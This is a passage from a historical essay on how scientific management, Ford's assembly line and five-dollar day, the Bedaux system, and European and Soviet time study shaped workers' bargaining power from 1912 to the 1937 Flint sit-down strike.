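Complaints about private factories led to an investigation instead of a law. In 1912 Congress created a Commission on Industrial Relations to find the causes of labour unrest, with three members each representing employers, workers and the public. In April 1914 it held four days of hearings on efficiency systems. Union witnesses testified that scientific management was ordinary piece work under a new name and would destroy their organisations. Consultants testified that unions prevented the highest output. Other witnesses thought employers could combine scientific management with collective bargaining.

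Faced with this disagreement, the commission asked the economist Robert Hoxie to find out what happened in practice. His two assistants were Robert Valentine, an expert on employment management, and John Frey, a labour expert who edited the moulders' union journal. According to *｢ホクシー報告書｣ と科学的管理*, a Japanese study of the inquiry by Hirose (廣瀬), Hoxie collected the claims that Taylor, Gantt and Emerson made for their systems, set them beside the unions' objections, and drew up a list of questions that fills more than a hundred pages of his book. He and his assistants then visited factories that were nearly all under the guidance of Taylor, Gantt, Emerson or other leading consultants. This was a sensible choice, since any faults they found could not be blamed on amateurs.

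They found that practice fell well short of theory and varied widely between factories, even in shops organised by the leading consultants. Time studies and pay rates were often neither scientific nor fair, and workers had no regular way to bring a complaint or take part in a decision. Hoxie thought Taylor's idea of factory democracy, in which workers and managers alike obeyed scientific law, was "an unrealistic dream" for the time being, in Hirose's rendering. He judged whether the system was democratic by how much power workers had, compared with the employer, to express their demands and get them met, and by that test few practitioners were democrats.

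Hoxie also concluded that scientific management, even when managers applied it properly, tended to break up craft skills. Because it kept changing how people did their jobs, a union had no stable standard to bargain over. This was a judgement about where the system was heading, so Nelson's finding that skill levels in the early factories hardly changed does not refute it. But Hoxie did not want to stop the system. He thought more efficient production was useful and unavoidable, and that society should find ways to give workers back what they were losing.

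His findings got caught up in the commission's quarrels. Its members split five to four, partly over whether labour should put its effort into politics or into bargaining with employers. Basil Manly, its research director, wrote the report signed by the chairman and the three labour members, including James O'Connell, a former president of the machinists' union. Manly repeated Hoxie's verdict that scientific management was autocratic in practice, but left out Hoxie's next sentence, which postponed the question of whether it had to be. The commission never adopted Hoxie's own report. He published his results as a book, *Scientific Management and Labor*, in 1915, although he considered the research unfinished.

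In his review of the book, Charles Mixter called both of Hoxie's assistants "out and out labor men" and complained that Hoxie had tested Taylor's principles in factories that did not follow them. Mixter had a point about the assistants, since Frey was a union man and Valentine was supposed to balance him. His complaint about the factories is less convincing. If the shops that Taylor and the other leaders supervised did not follow the system, it is hard to see where Hoxie should have looked for it, and Nelson later found much the same gap between Taylor's theory and his clients' practice. Another reviewer, Dexter Kimball, was more sympathetic but thought Hoxie relied too much on other people's opinions and too little on first-hand knowledge of the methods.

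### A share in setting the standard

Some of Taylor's followers were already reconsidering their attitude to unions. Their society devoted an annual meeting in New York, around the start of 1915, to scientific management and labour. More than 100 people attended, and organised labour was on the programme, according to an old bulletin reproduced by the Society for Advancement of Management (2025). Taylor, who had never accepted bargaining over the pace of work, died that March, after which it became easier to disagree with him in public. Later that year Valentine told the society that efficiency required workers' consent, and that workers should give it through their own organisations.

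Morris Cooke, who had helped Taylor write his 1911 book, became the leading advocate of this view and worked closely with Samuel Gompers, the president of the AFL, during and after the war. Over the following decade, union leaders and engineers came to an understanding that the unions would stop fighting time study and help raise output, while the engineers accepted that workers' representatives should have a say in the standards. In Cleveland's women's clothing industry, the union and the manufacturers jointly supervised the time studies that set production standards from about 1920. In 1923 the machinists' union, which had led the campaign against Taylor, agreed to form joint committees with the managers of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad's repair shops to discuss how to do the work better.

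Both sides had practical reasons to agree. The engineers had learned at Watertown that a hostile workforce could lose them a client, and the unions had found that they couldn't get the stopwatch banned outside the government. The agreement also dealt with the weakness in Taylor's testimony, since a worker who thought a time was wrong could now complain to someone other than his manager.

But it depended on the union's strength. The machinists' union lost most of its members in the early 1920s, and most American factories had no union to consult. Cooke and his colleagues could recommend joint standards to employers at those factories but could not require them.

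## Ford's assembly line and the workers who quit, 1913–1929

Workers at Ford's Highland Park plant, in the Detroit area, had no union to bargain over time standards, and the stopwatch ban did not apply to private firms. But they could quit, and in 1913 almost 40,000 did. That same year, Ford began assembling cars on moving lines, which let managers set the pace of work without a piece rate or a foreman's order. The quitting helped workers get their pay doubled, but the line got faster.

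### How the line set the pace

In the first car factories, men built each car on sawhorses in the middle of a room. They walked to bins and benches around the edges to fetch parts and file them to fit. A manager who saw a man crossing the floor couldn't easily tell whether he needed a part or wanted a rest (Raff 1995, *The Puzzling Profusion of Compensation Systems in the Interwar Automobile Industry*).

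From 1908 Ford concentrated on a single car, the Model T, and invested heavily in machines that each did one operation so accurately that most parts no longer needed filing to fit. The company then moved the work to the men, so they did much less walking. According to *My Life and Work* (Ford and Crowther, 1922), Henry Ford took the general idea from the overhead trolleys that Chicago meat packers used for beef carcasses.

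Ford first tried the assembly line in April 1913 on the magneto, which generated current for the ignition. One man had previously built each magneto from start to finish, but now 29 men each did one step. *Magneto Assembly at the Ford Highland Park Plant, 1913*, The Henry Ford museum's note on a photograph of the line, explains that each man shoved the flywheel along to the next. This was not yet machine pacing, in which a conveyor or machine sets the speed of work. The company later tested different speeds for the moving work and settled on 44 inches a minute, after finding 60 too fast and 18 too slow.

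*My Life and Work* gives the labour time per magneto as about 20 minutes before the assembly line, 13 minutes 10 seconds after the company divided the job, 7 minutes after it raised the line so that nobody had to stoop, and 5 minutes after it tested different line speeds. The first figure is doubtful, because the book also says a worker using the old method made 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, or one every 13.5 to 15.5 minutes. If that is right, dividing the job saved very little time at first, the total gain was about threefold rather than fourfold, and nearly all of it came from raising the line and adjusting its speed.

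The chassis figures are better supported. The best average under the old method was 12 hours 28 minutes of labour per chassis. When Ford's engineers had a rope and windlass drag each chassis 250 feet past piles of parts, with six assemblers walking beside it, the time dropped to 5 hours 50 minutes. In 1914, a waist-high line with the work split into smaller jobs cut it to 1 hour 33 minutes. The Henry Ford museum gives nearly the same first and last figures, and adds that a chain was driving the line by early 1914.

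Under Taylor's differential rate, a machinist at Midvale who turned nine forgings instead of ten lost money, but he could still choose to make fewer. On Ford's chassis line, the chassis moved past at six feet a minute, and a man had to finish his task before it was out of reach. If he fell behind, the men after him could not do their jobs properly, and anyone nearby could see where the trouble was. The foreman no longer had to tell each man to hurry, but he also couldn't let a tired man slow down as a favour, because everyone on the line had to work at the same speed.

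Ford paid these men by the hour. Raff explains that this suited the line because a man who worked faster than the rest only piled up output in front of the next man, so the company gained nothing by rewarding him. It made more sense to fix a pace, pay the men who kept to it and dismiss the others. Without a piece rate to cut, the employer could get the same result by speeding up the conveyor. William Klann, a Ford production foreman, recalled that after the pay rise of 1914 "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines."

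Ford kept using older methods of control alongside the assembly line. From about 1913, it timed thousands of operations and set a required output for almost every job. It also sharply increased the ratio of supervisors to workers between 1913 and 1915, according to Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*. They suspect it did so because a man who slacked now held up so many others. Workers in car plants still found ways to restrict output together, even on assembly lines.

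### Almost four men for every job

The table shows how many workers left Ford before and after the January 1914 pay rise, using figures that Raff and Summers take from the economist Sumner Slichter.

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers who left | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Annual turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Of those who left, dismissed | 8,490 | 926 | 27 |

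The average worker at Ford in 1913 stayed just over three months, so to keep its workforce steady the company had to hire 3.7 men for each job, or around 165 every working day. Raff and Summers think $30, about a week's pay at the new rate, is a generous estimate of what it cost to train and break in a new man. At $30 a man, turnover cost $111 per job and $1.5 million in all. Ford could have kept paying this, since its net income that year was $27 million.

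The timing of Ford's turnover doesn't fit very well with the many accounts that blame the assembly line, such as The Henry Ford (2013), which attributes the turnover to workers' dislike of the new methods. More than 7,300 workers left in March 1913, the month before the magneto trial, and most production workers were still not on a line at the end of the year. Turnover of 200 per cent was common in Detroit, and *Labor Turnover, Loyalty and Output* reports that some plants there reached 600 per cent in 1912 and 1913. But the changes that made the line possible had already reached much of Ford's factory. Most jobs had shrunk to a few movements. A Yale student who worked there one summer reported that a man could usually master them in five to ten minutes, and another student wrote that "you've got to work like hell in Ford's."

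Few of these men gave notice. Of those who left in March 1913, 71 per cent stayed away for five days in a row, after which the company struck them off. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent, so some 1,300 or 1,400 jobs went to men who had not done them before. The labour economist John Commons wrote that workers like these were "conducting a continuous unorganized strike". This strike had no list of demands and needed no leaders or meetings, so the company had nobody to arrest or buy off.

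The company had to work out for itself what the men wanted, so in the summer of 1913 it asked John R. Lee, its first personnel manager, to investigate. He blamed long hours, low wages, bad housing and home troubles, poor shop conditions and, perhaps most important, foremen who handled the men badly. In October Ford raised wages by 15 per cent, replaced a jumble of pay rates with a simple scale, and moved the power to dismiss workers from foremen to the Employment Department. The men had won a real limit on discipline without a union. Fewer than 800 left in October, but the number apparently rose sharply again in November and December.

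### The five-dollar day and the home inspectors

On 5 January 1914 Ford announced that it would cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raise the minimum pay for qualifying workers from about $2.34 a day to $5. A week later, when the plan took effect, some 12,000 men gathered outside the plant in temperatures near 0°F, hoping for work. The police turned a fire hose on the men, who left to dry or change their clothes and then came back.

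The $5 consisted of a wage and a share of the profits. A man on 34 cents an hour got another 28.5 cents an hour as profit, for a total of $5 over eight hours. Ford could stop the profit payment without cutting anyone's wage, and at first it committed to the plan for only a year. Single men under 22 did not qualify unless they supported relatives. Most women did not qualify at first either; EBSCO dates their inclusion to October 1916. From autumn 1914, workers also needed six months' service.

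He also had to live in a way the company approved of. Lee ran the Sociological Department, which was founded in 1913 according to Loizedes and Sonnad's *Fordist Applied Research*. Its investigators visited workers' homes to decide who deserved the profit share. Raff and Summers put the number of investigators at 150, while Ford recalled about 50. A worker could lose his share for heavy drinking, gambling, an untidy house, unwholesome food or failing to save. Ford also wanted to stop immigrant families from taking in lodgers. A man who lost his share got it back in full if he reformed within thirty days, and in part if he took longer.

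By Ford's figures, 60 per cent of the workers qualified at once and 87 per cent within a year, so the inspectors can't have been very hard to satisfy. But although the company had cut the working day from nine hours to eight, it now had a say in what workers ate for dinner. Workers had resisted managerial control by quitting, and part of the company's response was to extend that control to their homes.

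### Was it an efficiency wage?

Economists call a wage above the market rate an efficiency wage if the employer pays it to cut turnover or get more effort, and earns back the cost. Raff and Summers considered several other explanations for the five-dollar day and conclude that it was an efficiency wage.

Ford did not need to raise pay to attract applicants, since men were already queuing for its jobs in 1913. Nor did it want better-qualified workers, because its engineers were removing skill from the work. The crowds at the gate suggest that Ford raised pay well beyond what it needed to fill its jobs, so compensation for unpleasant work probably does not explain the raise.

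Generosity, or a wish for fame, is harder to rule out as a motive. Henry Ford owned 58.5 per cent of the company and could to some extent do as he liked. But the company expected the plan to cost $10 million in 1914, about half its forecast profit, and the other shareholders made no serious objection, though some of them were willing to sue him. Ford also invited only three Detroit newspapers to the announcement, which makes it less likely that he was seeking world fame.

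The saving on turnover looks like the obvious motive until one works it out. Raff and Summers write the daily cost of a worker as

C = w + (i + q)T

where w is the daily wage, i the daily interest rate, q the share of workers who leave each day and T the cost of training a replacement. The interest rate for a single day is so small that they ignore it. They also remove the part of the fall in turnover that they attribute to the recession of 1914, when men had fewer other jobs to go to. This may have been as much as half of it. The remaining fall in q is 0.52 percentage points a day. With T at $30, that saves about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6 per cent of a pay rise of $2.66.

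Losing a worker cost Ford more than the training of his replacement. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think* describes a recent study of a Chinese smartphone factory, where a stable workforce proved valuable even though much of the work needed little skill. A stable workforce was probably valuable at Highland Park too, where so many jobs depended on the ones before them. Still, avoiding these hidden costs could have paid for the plan by itself only if they were many times the training cost.

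The gain more likely came from greater effort. Absence fell from 10 per cent of workers in October 1913 to 2.5 per cent a year later. Ford made about 15 per cent more cars a day in 1914 than in 1913, with 14 per cent fewer workers and a shorter day. The wage had roughly doubled, but labour cost per chassis rose by only 43 per cent over the year, from $17.03 to $24.39, and net income grew to almost $32 million. Raff and Summers estimate that productivity jumped by 40 to 70 per cent. However, the chain-driven chassis lines began running within weeks of the pay rise, so some of the measured gain must have come from the lines, and yearly figures can't separate the two effects.

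The pay rise and the assembly line also depended on each other. Workers put up with a faster conveyor because they earned twice what another factory would pay, and the added speed helped to fund their wages.

Ford may also have been paying for labour peace. Raff and Summers suggest that workers on such an interdependent system could do great damage by acting together, and that the company was in effect bargaining with them before they organised. EBSCO also cites Ford's dread of union organisers. The fear was reasonable, since agitation by the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, had shut Studebaker's car plants in the spring of 1913. On this view, the quitting mattered more as a warning that workers might organise than as an expense, which seems right given how small the training bill was.

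### Why rivals were slow to copy the line

Ford let journalists see and describe its methods in detail, but other carmakers were slow to adopt them. The five-dollar day baffled Studebaker's directors, who reassured themselves that it "contravenes all economic laws". That February, their managers proposed piece rates to raise output.

Raff distinguishes bringing the work to the men from controlling their pace centrally, two changes that people often confuse. In 1913 Studebaker rearranged its floor so that the work came to the men, which cut the labour in each car by about 47 per cent, and it planned conveyors that it expected to replace 500 workers. But it went on buying general-purpose machines, so its men still did skilled work and largely controlled how long they took over it. Central control of the pace came only with accurate, interchangeable parts, which required a huge investment in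 special machinery. Suppliers didn't want to buy machines that could serve only one customer, so a carmaker had to pay for most of them itself.

Such machinery paid off only if the company sold a great many identical cars. Packard and other makers of expensive cars had short production runs and buyers who valued handwork, and some firms built special-purpose vehicles. These companies could survive alongside Ford because their customers did not want a Model T.

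The first big company to fully adopt Ford's methods was Chevrolet, around 1923, after its parent General Motors hired Ford's former production manager, William Knudsen. Chrysler's Plymouth followed in 1929. By then Ford, General Motors and Chrysler made two-thirds of American vehicles but had only 26 per cent of the industry's plants. The typical car factory did not use mass production, even though a typical car worker may well have had a routine job. The Depression closed many of the remaining craft firms, which had kept skilled workforces that would have been expensive to rebuild. Mass producers could lay workers off and train new ones cheaply.

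Conveyor assembly also spread to other goods in the 1920s, including radios and vacuum cleaners, which manufacturers could sell in large numbers with few variations. Makers of products that changed with each order had little reason to adopt it.

### How quitting lost its force

Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic, left the Dodge plant for Ford but was too tired in the evenings to read or go to a play, so he went back to Dodge. He could do this because another carmaker wanted his skill. As more companies adopted Ford's methods, there were fewer factories with a slower pace for workers to go to, and a man who had learned only one small job had less to offer those factories.

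Pay also became a weaker reason to stay at Ford. The minimum was $6 a day by 1921, but on the price index Raff and Summers use, that bought only about what $3.40 had bought in 1914. Other carmakers had also raised their pay as they took up Ford's techniques. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compared Ford's records for 1918–1947 with census data and found that the company paid less than white workers earned elsewhere in the car industry. Turnover rose accordingly. Ford no longer bothered to keep records of it, but *My Life and Work* puts it at 3 to 6 per cent a month in 1922, or 36 to 72 per cent a year, up from 16 per cent in 1915.

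The company could be this indifferent partly because it had many people to hire. In 1914 three-quarters of its workers were foreign-born, and more than half were recent immigrants from parts of southern and eastern Europe with little industry. After the war it also hired Black workers, many of them migrants from the South, when similar firms would not. Foote, Whatley and Wright (2003), in *Arbitraging a Discriminatory Labor Market*, found that Ford paid them almost exactly what it paid white workers, but that they quit less often than white workers in similar conditions, and that the company took advantage of this by placing them in hot and dangerous foundry jobs that other men tended to leave. By 1940, according to *Making the Effort* (1995), Ford employed half the Black men in Detroit and 14 per cent of the white men. For young married Black men, it was almost the only employer that paid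 enough to support a family, and they had to work harder to keep the job.

This is the clearest evidence that quitting depended on having alternatives. The two groups had the same employer and pay, but the men with fewer alternatives put up with worse work.

Quitting also fell nationwide, from 100.9 quits per 100 factory workers in 1920 to 25.8 in 1928, according to Owen's *History of Labor Turnover in the U.S.* Some economists credit personnel departments, promotion ladders and pay that rose with length of service, all of which gave workers more to lose by leaving. Others point to a shortage of jobs and new limits on immigration. But the immigration limits should have increased the bargaining power of existing workers by making them harder to replace, so the limits alone can't explain its loss. When the Second World War made jobs plentiful, workers began quitting in large numbers again.

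Discipline at Ford became harsher after the home inspections ended. Jennifer Keene, in her introduction to Literary Digest's *Henry Ford's Five-Day Week* (1922), dates the end of the conduct rules to 1921 and calls them nearly impossible to enforce. During the 1920s the company relied increasingly on its Service Department, a private police force under its security chief, Harry Bennett, which spied on workers and got rid of suspected union supporters. Ford claimed to dismiss hardly anyone. In 1919, the last year for which it kept figures, it counted only 80 outright discharges, but it also let 3,702 workers go for refusing a job or demanding a transfer without giving a reason.

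Car workers needed some way to act together to get a slower line, and most did not have one until the 1930s. In April 1929, Labor Research Association's *The Auto Industry and Its Workers* described the need for unions in the industry as desperate.

Quitting had raised pay, shortened the day and curbed the foremen, but it never slowed the line. Lee's five causes of discontent do not include the speed of the work, although he did mention exhausting work as a reason to shorten the day. When a worker quits, his employer has to guess what would have kept him and gets to choose the remedy. Ford chose to raise pay rather than slow the line, because its profits depended on the pace. Those profits were enormous, so it could afford the raise, but it had reason to pay more only while the men could find other work and it needed people to replace them the next morning.

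## The Bedaux system and the spread abroad, 1918–1945

A moving assembly line was profitable only for companies that sold large numbers of identical goods. An employer who wanted more work out of the machines he already had could hire Charles Bedaux instead. Bedaux, a Frenchman, arrived in the United States in 1906 and worked as a dishwasher, a tunnel labourer and an insurance salesman before taking a clerical job at a chemical company in St. Louis. There he watched an efficiency expert at work, told the managers that the man had achieved very little, and got the job himself. In *The Diffusion of Scientific Management*, Steven Kreis (1992) draws on the records of Bedaux's British company and concludes that Bedaux had no original ideas about management but was better at selling it than anyone in Taylor's circle.

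### One unit for every job

Taylor's time studies produced a separate standard time for each job. Bedaux converted these times into a single unit, the B, which stood for one minute of work and rest combined, in proportions that depended on the strain of the work. A worker at a normal pace therefore produced 60 Bs an hour at any job, and Bedaux's engineers thought 80 was possible in a well-run factory.

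The employer guaranteed the worker a base wage and paid a bonus of one-sixtieth of the hourly rate for each B above 60 in an hour. Bedaux recommended giving 75 per cent of the bonus to the worker and the rest to supervisors and people who helped production indirectly. If a packer's base rate is 60 cents an hour, each extra B is worth one cent. If she reaches 80 Bs in an hour, the bonus is 20 cents, and she gets 15 cents of it. Her output is a third above normal, and her pay, at 75 cents an hour, is 25 per cent above base.

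In this example the employer saves nothing on labour above 60 Bs, because he pays out all 20 cents to somebody. He saves below that, since a worker who goes from 25 Bs to 60 earns no bonus. A weekly sheet from British-American Tobacco in March 1929 shows how large this saving could be. The average across twelve operations had risen by about 72 per cent, from 23.2 Bs an hour before Bedaux's engineers arrived to 39.8. Output in soldering more than doubled, while output in nailing cases hardly changed. The average was still a third short of the bonus threshold, and only the packers, on one day, averaged more than 60. If base wages stayed the same, the labour cost of each B fell by about 42 per cent and the company paid very little bonus.

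The rise may be exaggerated. Bedaux's own engineers measured the starting figures, and they had an interest in finding them low. One engineer said that workers reached 80 Bs because the company removed unnecessary steps and delays, not because they worked faster. Some of the gain probably came from such changes, since the engineers rearranged machines and materials, but a weekly sheet can't separate this from the effect of harder work.

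The system depended on knowing how much rest each kind of work required. Bedaux claimed to have solved this problem, which had also troubled Taylor, and his engineers supposedly worked from a chart of effort and rest. Kreis asked former Bedaux engineers, consultants and historians in Britain and the United States about it, and none could recall such a chart. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of British unions, examined the system and dismissed its scientific claim as "unsound". *"Bedaux" and the Workers*, a 1937 article in a British socialist journal, quotes this verdict and adds that when workers successfully resisted a standard, the engineers investigated and set a lower one. Standards changed in this way were at least partly the result of bargaining.

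Managers could still use the B even if it had no scientific basis. The office posted each worker's score the next day and sent department heads a weekly sheet with everyone's results in the same unit. A director who had never packed or soldered could compare packers with solderers and see who was behind.

### Who bought it

Bedaux's company published these figures for its growth. They include plants where its engineers were still installing the system.

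| | Engineers | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 2 | 3 |
| 1925 | 19 | 85 |
| 1928 | 94 | 233 |
| 1929 | 114 | 346 |
| 1931 | 205 | 632 |

The number of plants using the Bedaux system almost doubled between 1929 and 1931, as the Depression set in. Bedaux promised employers that unit costs would fall by 20 per cent while wages rose by 15 or 20 per cent, and he did not ask them to reorganise the whole firm first. His engineers finished 46 per cent of their British installations within a year, much faster than anyone could install Taylor's full system.

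Companies that did not hire Bedaux felt the same pressure. Du Pont had dropped its Efficiency Division after the accidents in its dynamite works. When its sales fell from $203 million in 1929 to $118 million in 1932, during the Depression, its managers went back to time study and incentive pay to cut costs. According to John Rumm's history of industrial engineering at Du Pont, the company had 28 industrial engineers in 1928 and more than 200 by 1940.

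The savings did not always appear. Cooper's, a Glasgow biscuit maker, paid Bedaux more than £3,000 in fees and spent another £12,000 on machinery his engineer recommended. Its wage bill rose by £5,000 a year, and it ended up losing about £2,000 a year.

By one estimate, Bedaux had sold his services to 500 American firms, 225 British, 144 French, 49 Italian and 39 Dutch by 1937. Kreis writes that more than 500 British firms had used the system by 1945, but his yearly figures add up to only 369, so the British total is uncertain. On either count, Bedaux reached far more factories than Taylor's associates had, and his system was used in many food, chemical and textile factories.

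### Sabotage by supervisors

Many British foremen and works managers saw the Bedaux system as an attack on their authority. Planning offices had already taken over much of the foreman's job in some factories, and now an outside engineer with a stopwatch was telling the owners how hard their departments worked. Some supervisors responded with what Kreis calls sabotage, exposing the engineers' studies as wrong and unscientific. They were well placed to do this because they knew the work, while the engineer had usually been measuring it for only three or four weeks.

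Bedaux's bonus rule gave supervisors a reason to cooperate, since they shared in the quarter of each bonus that did not go to the worker. Before leaving each factory, his engineers also trained a few workers to continue the timing. Kreis does not say how often sabotage succeeded, but the growing list of clients suggests it rarely stopped an installation.

Managers wanted a measure of work that did not depend on the foreman. One Du Pont official complained that foremen did not know what a normal pace was, and that a foreman had to be "judge and prosecutor at the same time". With such a measure in place, a foreman could no longer protect his men just by saying that they were working hard.

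### What the strikers won

The Ministry of Labour recorded 36 stoppages against the Bedaux system between 1929 and 1939, or about one for every six British firms that adopted it in those years. The 28 with reliable records lasted 20 days on average. (This may be too low. Kreis also counts twelve strikes of 30 to 60 days and two of more than four months, which would come to at least 600 days between them, while 28 strikes of 20 days come to only 560.)

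One of the larger strikes took place at Wolsey, a maker of socks and knitwear in Leicestershire. Newitt, in *The Bedaux Strike at Wolsey*, interviewed Millicent Hillebrand, who worked at the Leicester factory on a base wage of 32 shillings and sixpence a week. She remembered that the engineers timed girls of about sixteen, who were quicker than older women. The company paid the bonus in a separate envelope, which Bedaux thought made workers feel prosperous. One week Hillebrand's envelope contained a halfpenny. If Wolsey used the 75 per cent share, she had earned it with about five minutes' work above the standard in a 48-hour week.

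The hosiery union tried to remove the system's hardships rather than reject it outright, and got a promise that Wolsey would not extend it to other factories until the union was reasonably satisfied. In December 1931 the company broke this promise at its Coalville factory. The women there refused to work the system, the company locked them out, and workers at its other factories went on strike. Some 2,000 women and 1,000 men were involved. Leicester's tram workers gave generously to the collections because they expected to face the system next. Wolsey's directors said the union was interfering with their right to run the business, but on 10 February 1932 they agreed to alter the system and re-time the jobs. This time the standards were based on an average worker, and Hillebrand thought they were fair.

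The union had spent £25,000, about five weeks of Hillebrand's base wage for each striker. It could not have afforded many such strikes. Four years later, a trade journal observed that employers could introduce such systems fairly easily because the hosiery unions were weak.

This may help explain why British union leaders moved towards accepting the system. The TUC and the General Federation of Trade Unions both resolved to fight it to a standstill, but the TUC advised members who could not defeat it to get it modified. Weatherburn (2014), in *Scientific management at work*, finds that leaders of the TUC and of the large transport workers' union came to accept the B in the early 1930s. The engineering workers' union and the Communists were more hostile. By the end of the decade, union pressure in Britain had raised the worker's share of the bonus from 75 to 100 per cent, so that a worker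 at 80 Bs earned a third above base pay instead of a quarter. American workers did not get the same change until the 1950s.

Those were real gains, but they were limited to the standard and the pay. Whitston (1995), in *Scientific management practice in Britain*, finds that women and less skilled men were at the centre of the resistance, and that they modified the reorganisation of work but could not prevent it. His *Worker Resistance and Taylorism in Britain* (1997) likewise concludes that resistance won better terms but could not fundamentally change the new methods.

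The strikes did give the name Bedaux a bad reputation. When the company sent an engineer to the car-parts maker Joseph Lucas in 1938, it told him "not to mention the name Bedaux at any time". It renamed the Bedaux Office the Bonus and Control Office, and the B the Point or the Allowed Minute. Other firms had their own versions, such as the Rowntree Mark at a York chocolate factory and Imperial Chemical Industries' Standard Minute, which government munitions factories used during the Second World War. Workers could still see the stopwatch, but a union that had told its members to fight Bedaux now had to explain that a system called Points was much the same.

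### Time study and the unions in Europe

In 1927 the International Labour Office in Geneva published a report on scientific management in Europe by Paul Devinat, who handled the Office's relations with employers. Viewpoint Magazine's *Taylorism Between the Two Wars* (1983) describes a "fever" for rationalisation among European industrialists at the time. Rationalisation usually meant new machinery and company mergers as well as time study, and Devinat called it an irregular and haphazard extension of Taylorism.

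Swedish workers had a stronger labour movement than British workers did, and got more control over how managers used time study. In 1906 the unions had accepted piecework and the employer's right to manage in return for recognition. *Taylorism, Worker Resistance, and Industrial Relations in Sweden* (Mirsafian, 2023) follows the workers at Separator, a maker of milk separators. By 1907 its chief engineer had introduced piece rates based on time studies. He wrote that a key feature of his system was that workers did not understand it and so found it hard to manipulate. The number of Swedish metalworking factories using time study rose from 27 in 1930 to at least 213 in 1943.

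Separator's workers wanted to know as much about the time studies as the managers did. At one workshop the people doing the timing covered the wall clocks with cloth, and at another a union club bought clocks to lend to members. The workers tried to keep a steady pace while being timed, held classes on how managers calculated piece rates, and kept their own files of past studies. A 1936 agreement gave them access to the results, which they still could not interpret, so they asked the union to hire experts. The union's leaders were more enthusiastic about time study than the workers were. Its 1940 handbook on the subject, written partly by a company engineer, recommended using time study more widely.

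In 1944 the members elected Communists and independents to most of the seats on their negotiating team. The next year 123,000 metalworkers went on strike for five months, mainly over wages but also over time study. They did not regain their pre-war real wages, but they won a right to full information on how managers carried out the studies and calculated piece rates, as well as a joint committee to settle disputes. A national agreement in 1948 extended the joint system to other industries, but it also obliged the union federation to promote time study, which most employers were now sure to keep.

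German unions also took part in the rationalisation movement of the 1920s, although one of their slogans was "piecework is murder". The Nazis destroyed the independent unions in 1933 and soon abolished the elected works councils. Employers could go on measuring work without unions or councils, and Newitt notes that Bedaux's consultants were operating in Nazi Germany by 1935. France had more Bedaux clients than any other country in continental Europe, according to the 1937 estimate. Much less is known about how workers there responded, and Kreis warns that the British experience may not be typical.

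### Lenin, Gastev and the Soviet unions

Before the revolution, Lenin attacked Taylor's system as a way to squeeze more sweat out of workers and enslave them to machines. In April 1918, a few months after taking power, he said that Russia needed the system to raise productivity, and needed higher productivity to reach socialism. *The taylorization of Vladimir Ilich Lenin* (Scoville, 2001) argues that Taylor's claim to be scientific appealed to Marxists, who also called their socialism scientific. *Alexei Gastev and the Soviet Controversy over Taylorism, 1918-24* (Bailes, 1977) gives the simpler reason that Lenin needed more production.

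Alexei Gastev, a metalworker and popular poet, did the most to promote the idea. As secretary of the metalworkers' union in 1917–18, he helped persuade other union officials to accept incentive piece rates. In 1920, under the national council of trade unions, he founded what became the Central Labour Institute to study efficient movements and teach them to workers. Lenin asked his finance commissar to find money for it.

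In a 1919 article, Gastev predicted that workers would become so standardised that a letter or a number could identify them, and that mechanised systems would take over management from people. "Machines from being managed will become managers," he wrote, and he welcomed the change. Alexander Bogdanov, a leading Marxist thinker, replied that such a society would be like a barracks, and suspected that a small elite of engineers would control it. He wanted workers to take turns directing and carrying out the work.

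By 1923 Gastev had opponents inside the Communist Party who wanted more protection for workers and objected to setting output standards by stopwatch alone. Sochor (1981), in *Soviet Taylorism Revisited*, describes the dispute as one between ideologues, represented by Platon Kerzhentsev and his Time League, and pragmatists like Gastev. The two sides met at a national conference in March 1924, where only about a tenth of the 383 delegates were workers. The conference praised Gastev's institute and approved more intensive work wherever Soviet industry lagged behind capitalist countries. Valerian Kuibyshev, the senior party official there, said the country's strong unions would take care of any problems this caused.

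But the head of the union council had already told unions to support the institute, which belonged to the council. If a worker thought his standard time was too short, his union was on the side of the people who had set it. Bailes concludes that scientific managers captured the Soviet unions, which had lost most of their following in the civil war, and that this never happened to American unions. Swedish union leaders had favoured time study too, but their members could elect someone else and go on strike. In the Soviet Union the new managers, many of them former union leaders, denied that their interests could conflict with the workers'.

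According to a later Soviet estimate, Gastev's methods had reached nearly a million workers by 1938. Bailes says, however, that it is hard to know how factories applied the 1924 decisions. After 1929, under Stalin, managers used every available means to speed up industrialisation. Gastev and his institute disappeared in the purges of 1938.

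## Industrial unions and American labour law, 1933–1950

Ford could easily replace a man on the line, because a newcomer could learn most of its jobs in minutes. But a moving line has very little slack. If the workers at one station stop, the people after them soon run out of work and the people before them soon have nowhere to send theirs. The assembly line therefore weakened workers whose bargaining power came from skill, and gave semi-skilled workers a new kind of power that came from their position in the plant. A man who stopped alone could not use this power, because the foreman would replace him. Workers could use it only if they stopped together, at a point the company could not work around, and if the company could not quickly remove them.

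### The sit-down at Flint

General Motors (GM) was the world's largest manufacturer in 1936, with 69 car plants in 35 cities. American Heritage's *Shut the Goddam Plant!* explains why the United Automobile Workers (UAW), a new union with few members, thought it could stop GM. The company's Fisher Body division made all the bodies for its Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles, so closing a few Fisher plants would cripple the rest. According to *General Motors Recognizes United Auto Workers*, union leaders cited earlier strikes at Fisher Body in Cleveland in 1934 and at Chevrolet in Toledo in 1935 as evidence that GM was vulnerable at key plants.

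More than 47,000 people worked for GM in Flint, Michigan, and the organisers concentrated on those at two plants, Fisher One and Fisher Two. They met workers at home and in secret, because GM had spent $994,000 on private detectives between 1934 and mid-1936 to find union supporters and fire them. By late December 1936 about a tenth of GM's Flint workers had joined.

That was too few for an ordinary strike. In 1930 police had broken one at Fisher One by riding down the pickets. In a sit-down strike, workers stop working but stay beside their machines, so the employer can't bring in replacements and the police can't remove them without a fight among expensive equipment.

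Workers at Fisher Body in Cleveland sat down on 28 December. Two days later, according to EBSCO's *Flint Sit-Down Strike of 1936-1937*, fewer than fifty men started the sit-down at Fisher Two. That evening workers at Fisher One heard that GM was loading the body-panel stamping dies onto freight cars to move them to other plants, and they seized the building. Occupying the three plants could halt about 75 per cent of GM's car production.

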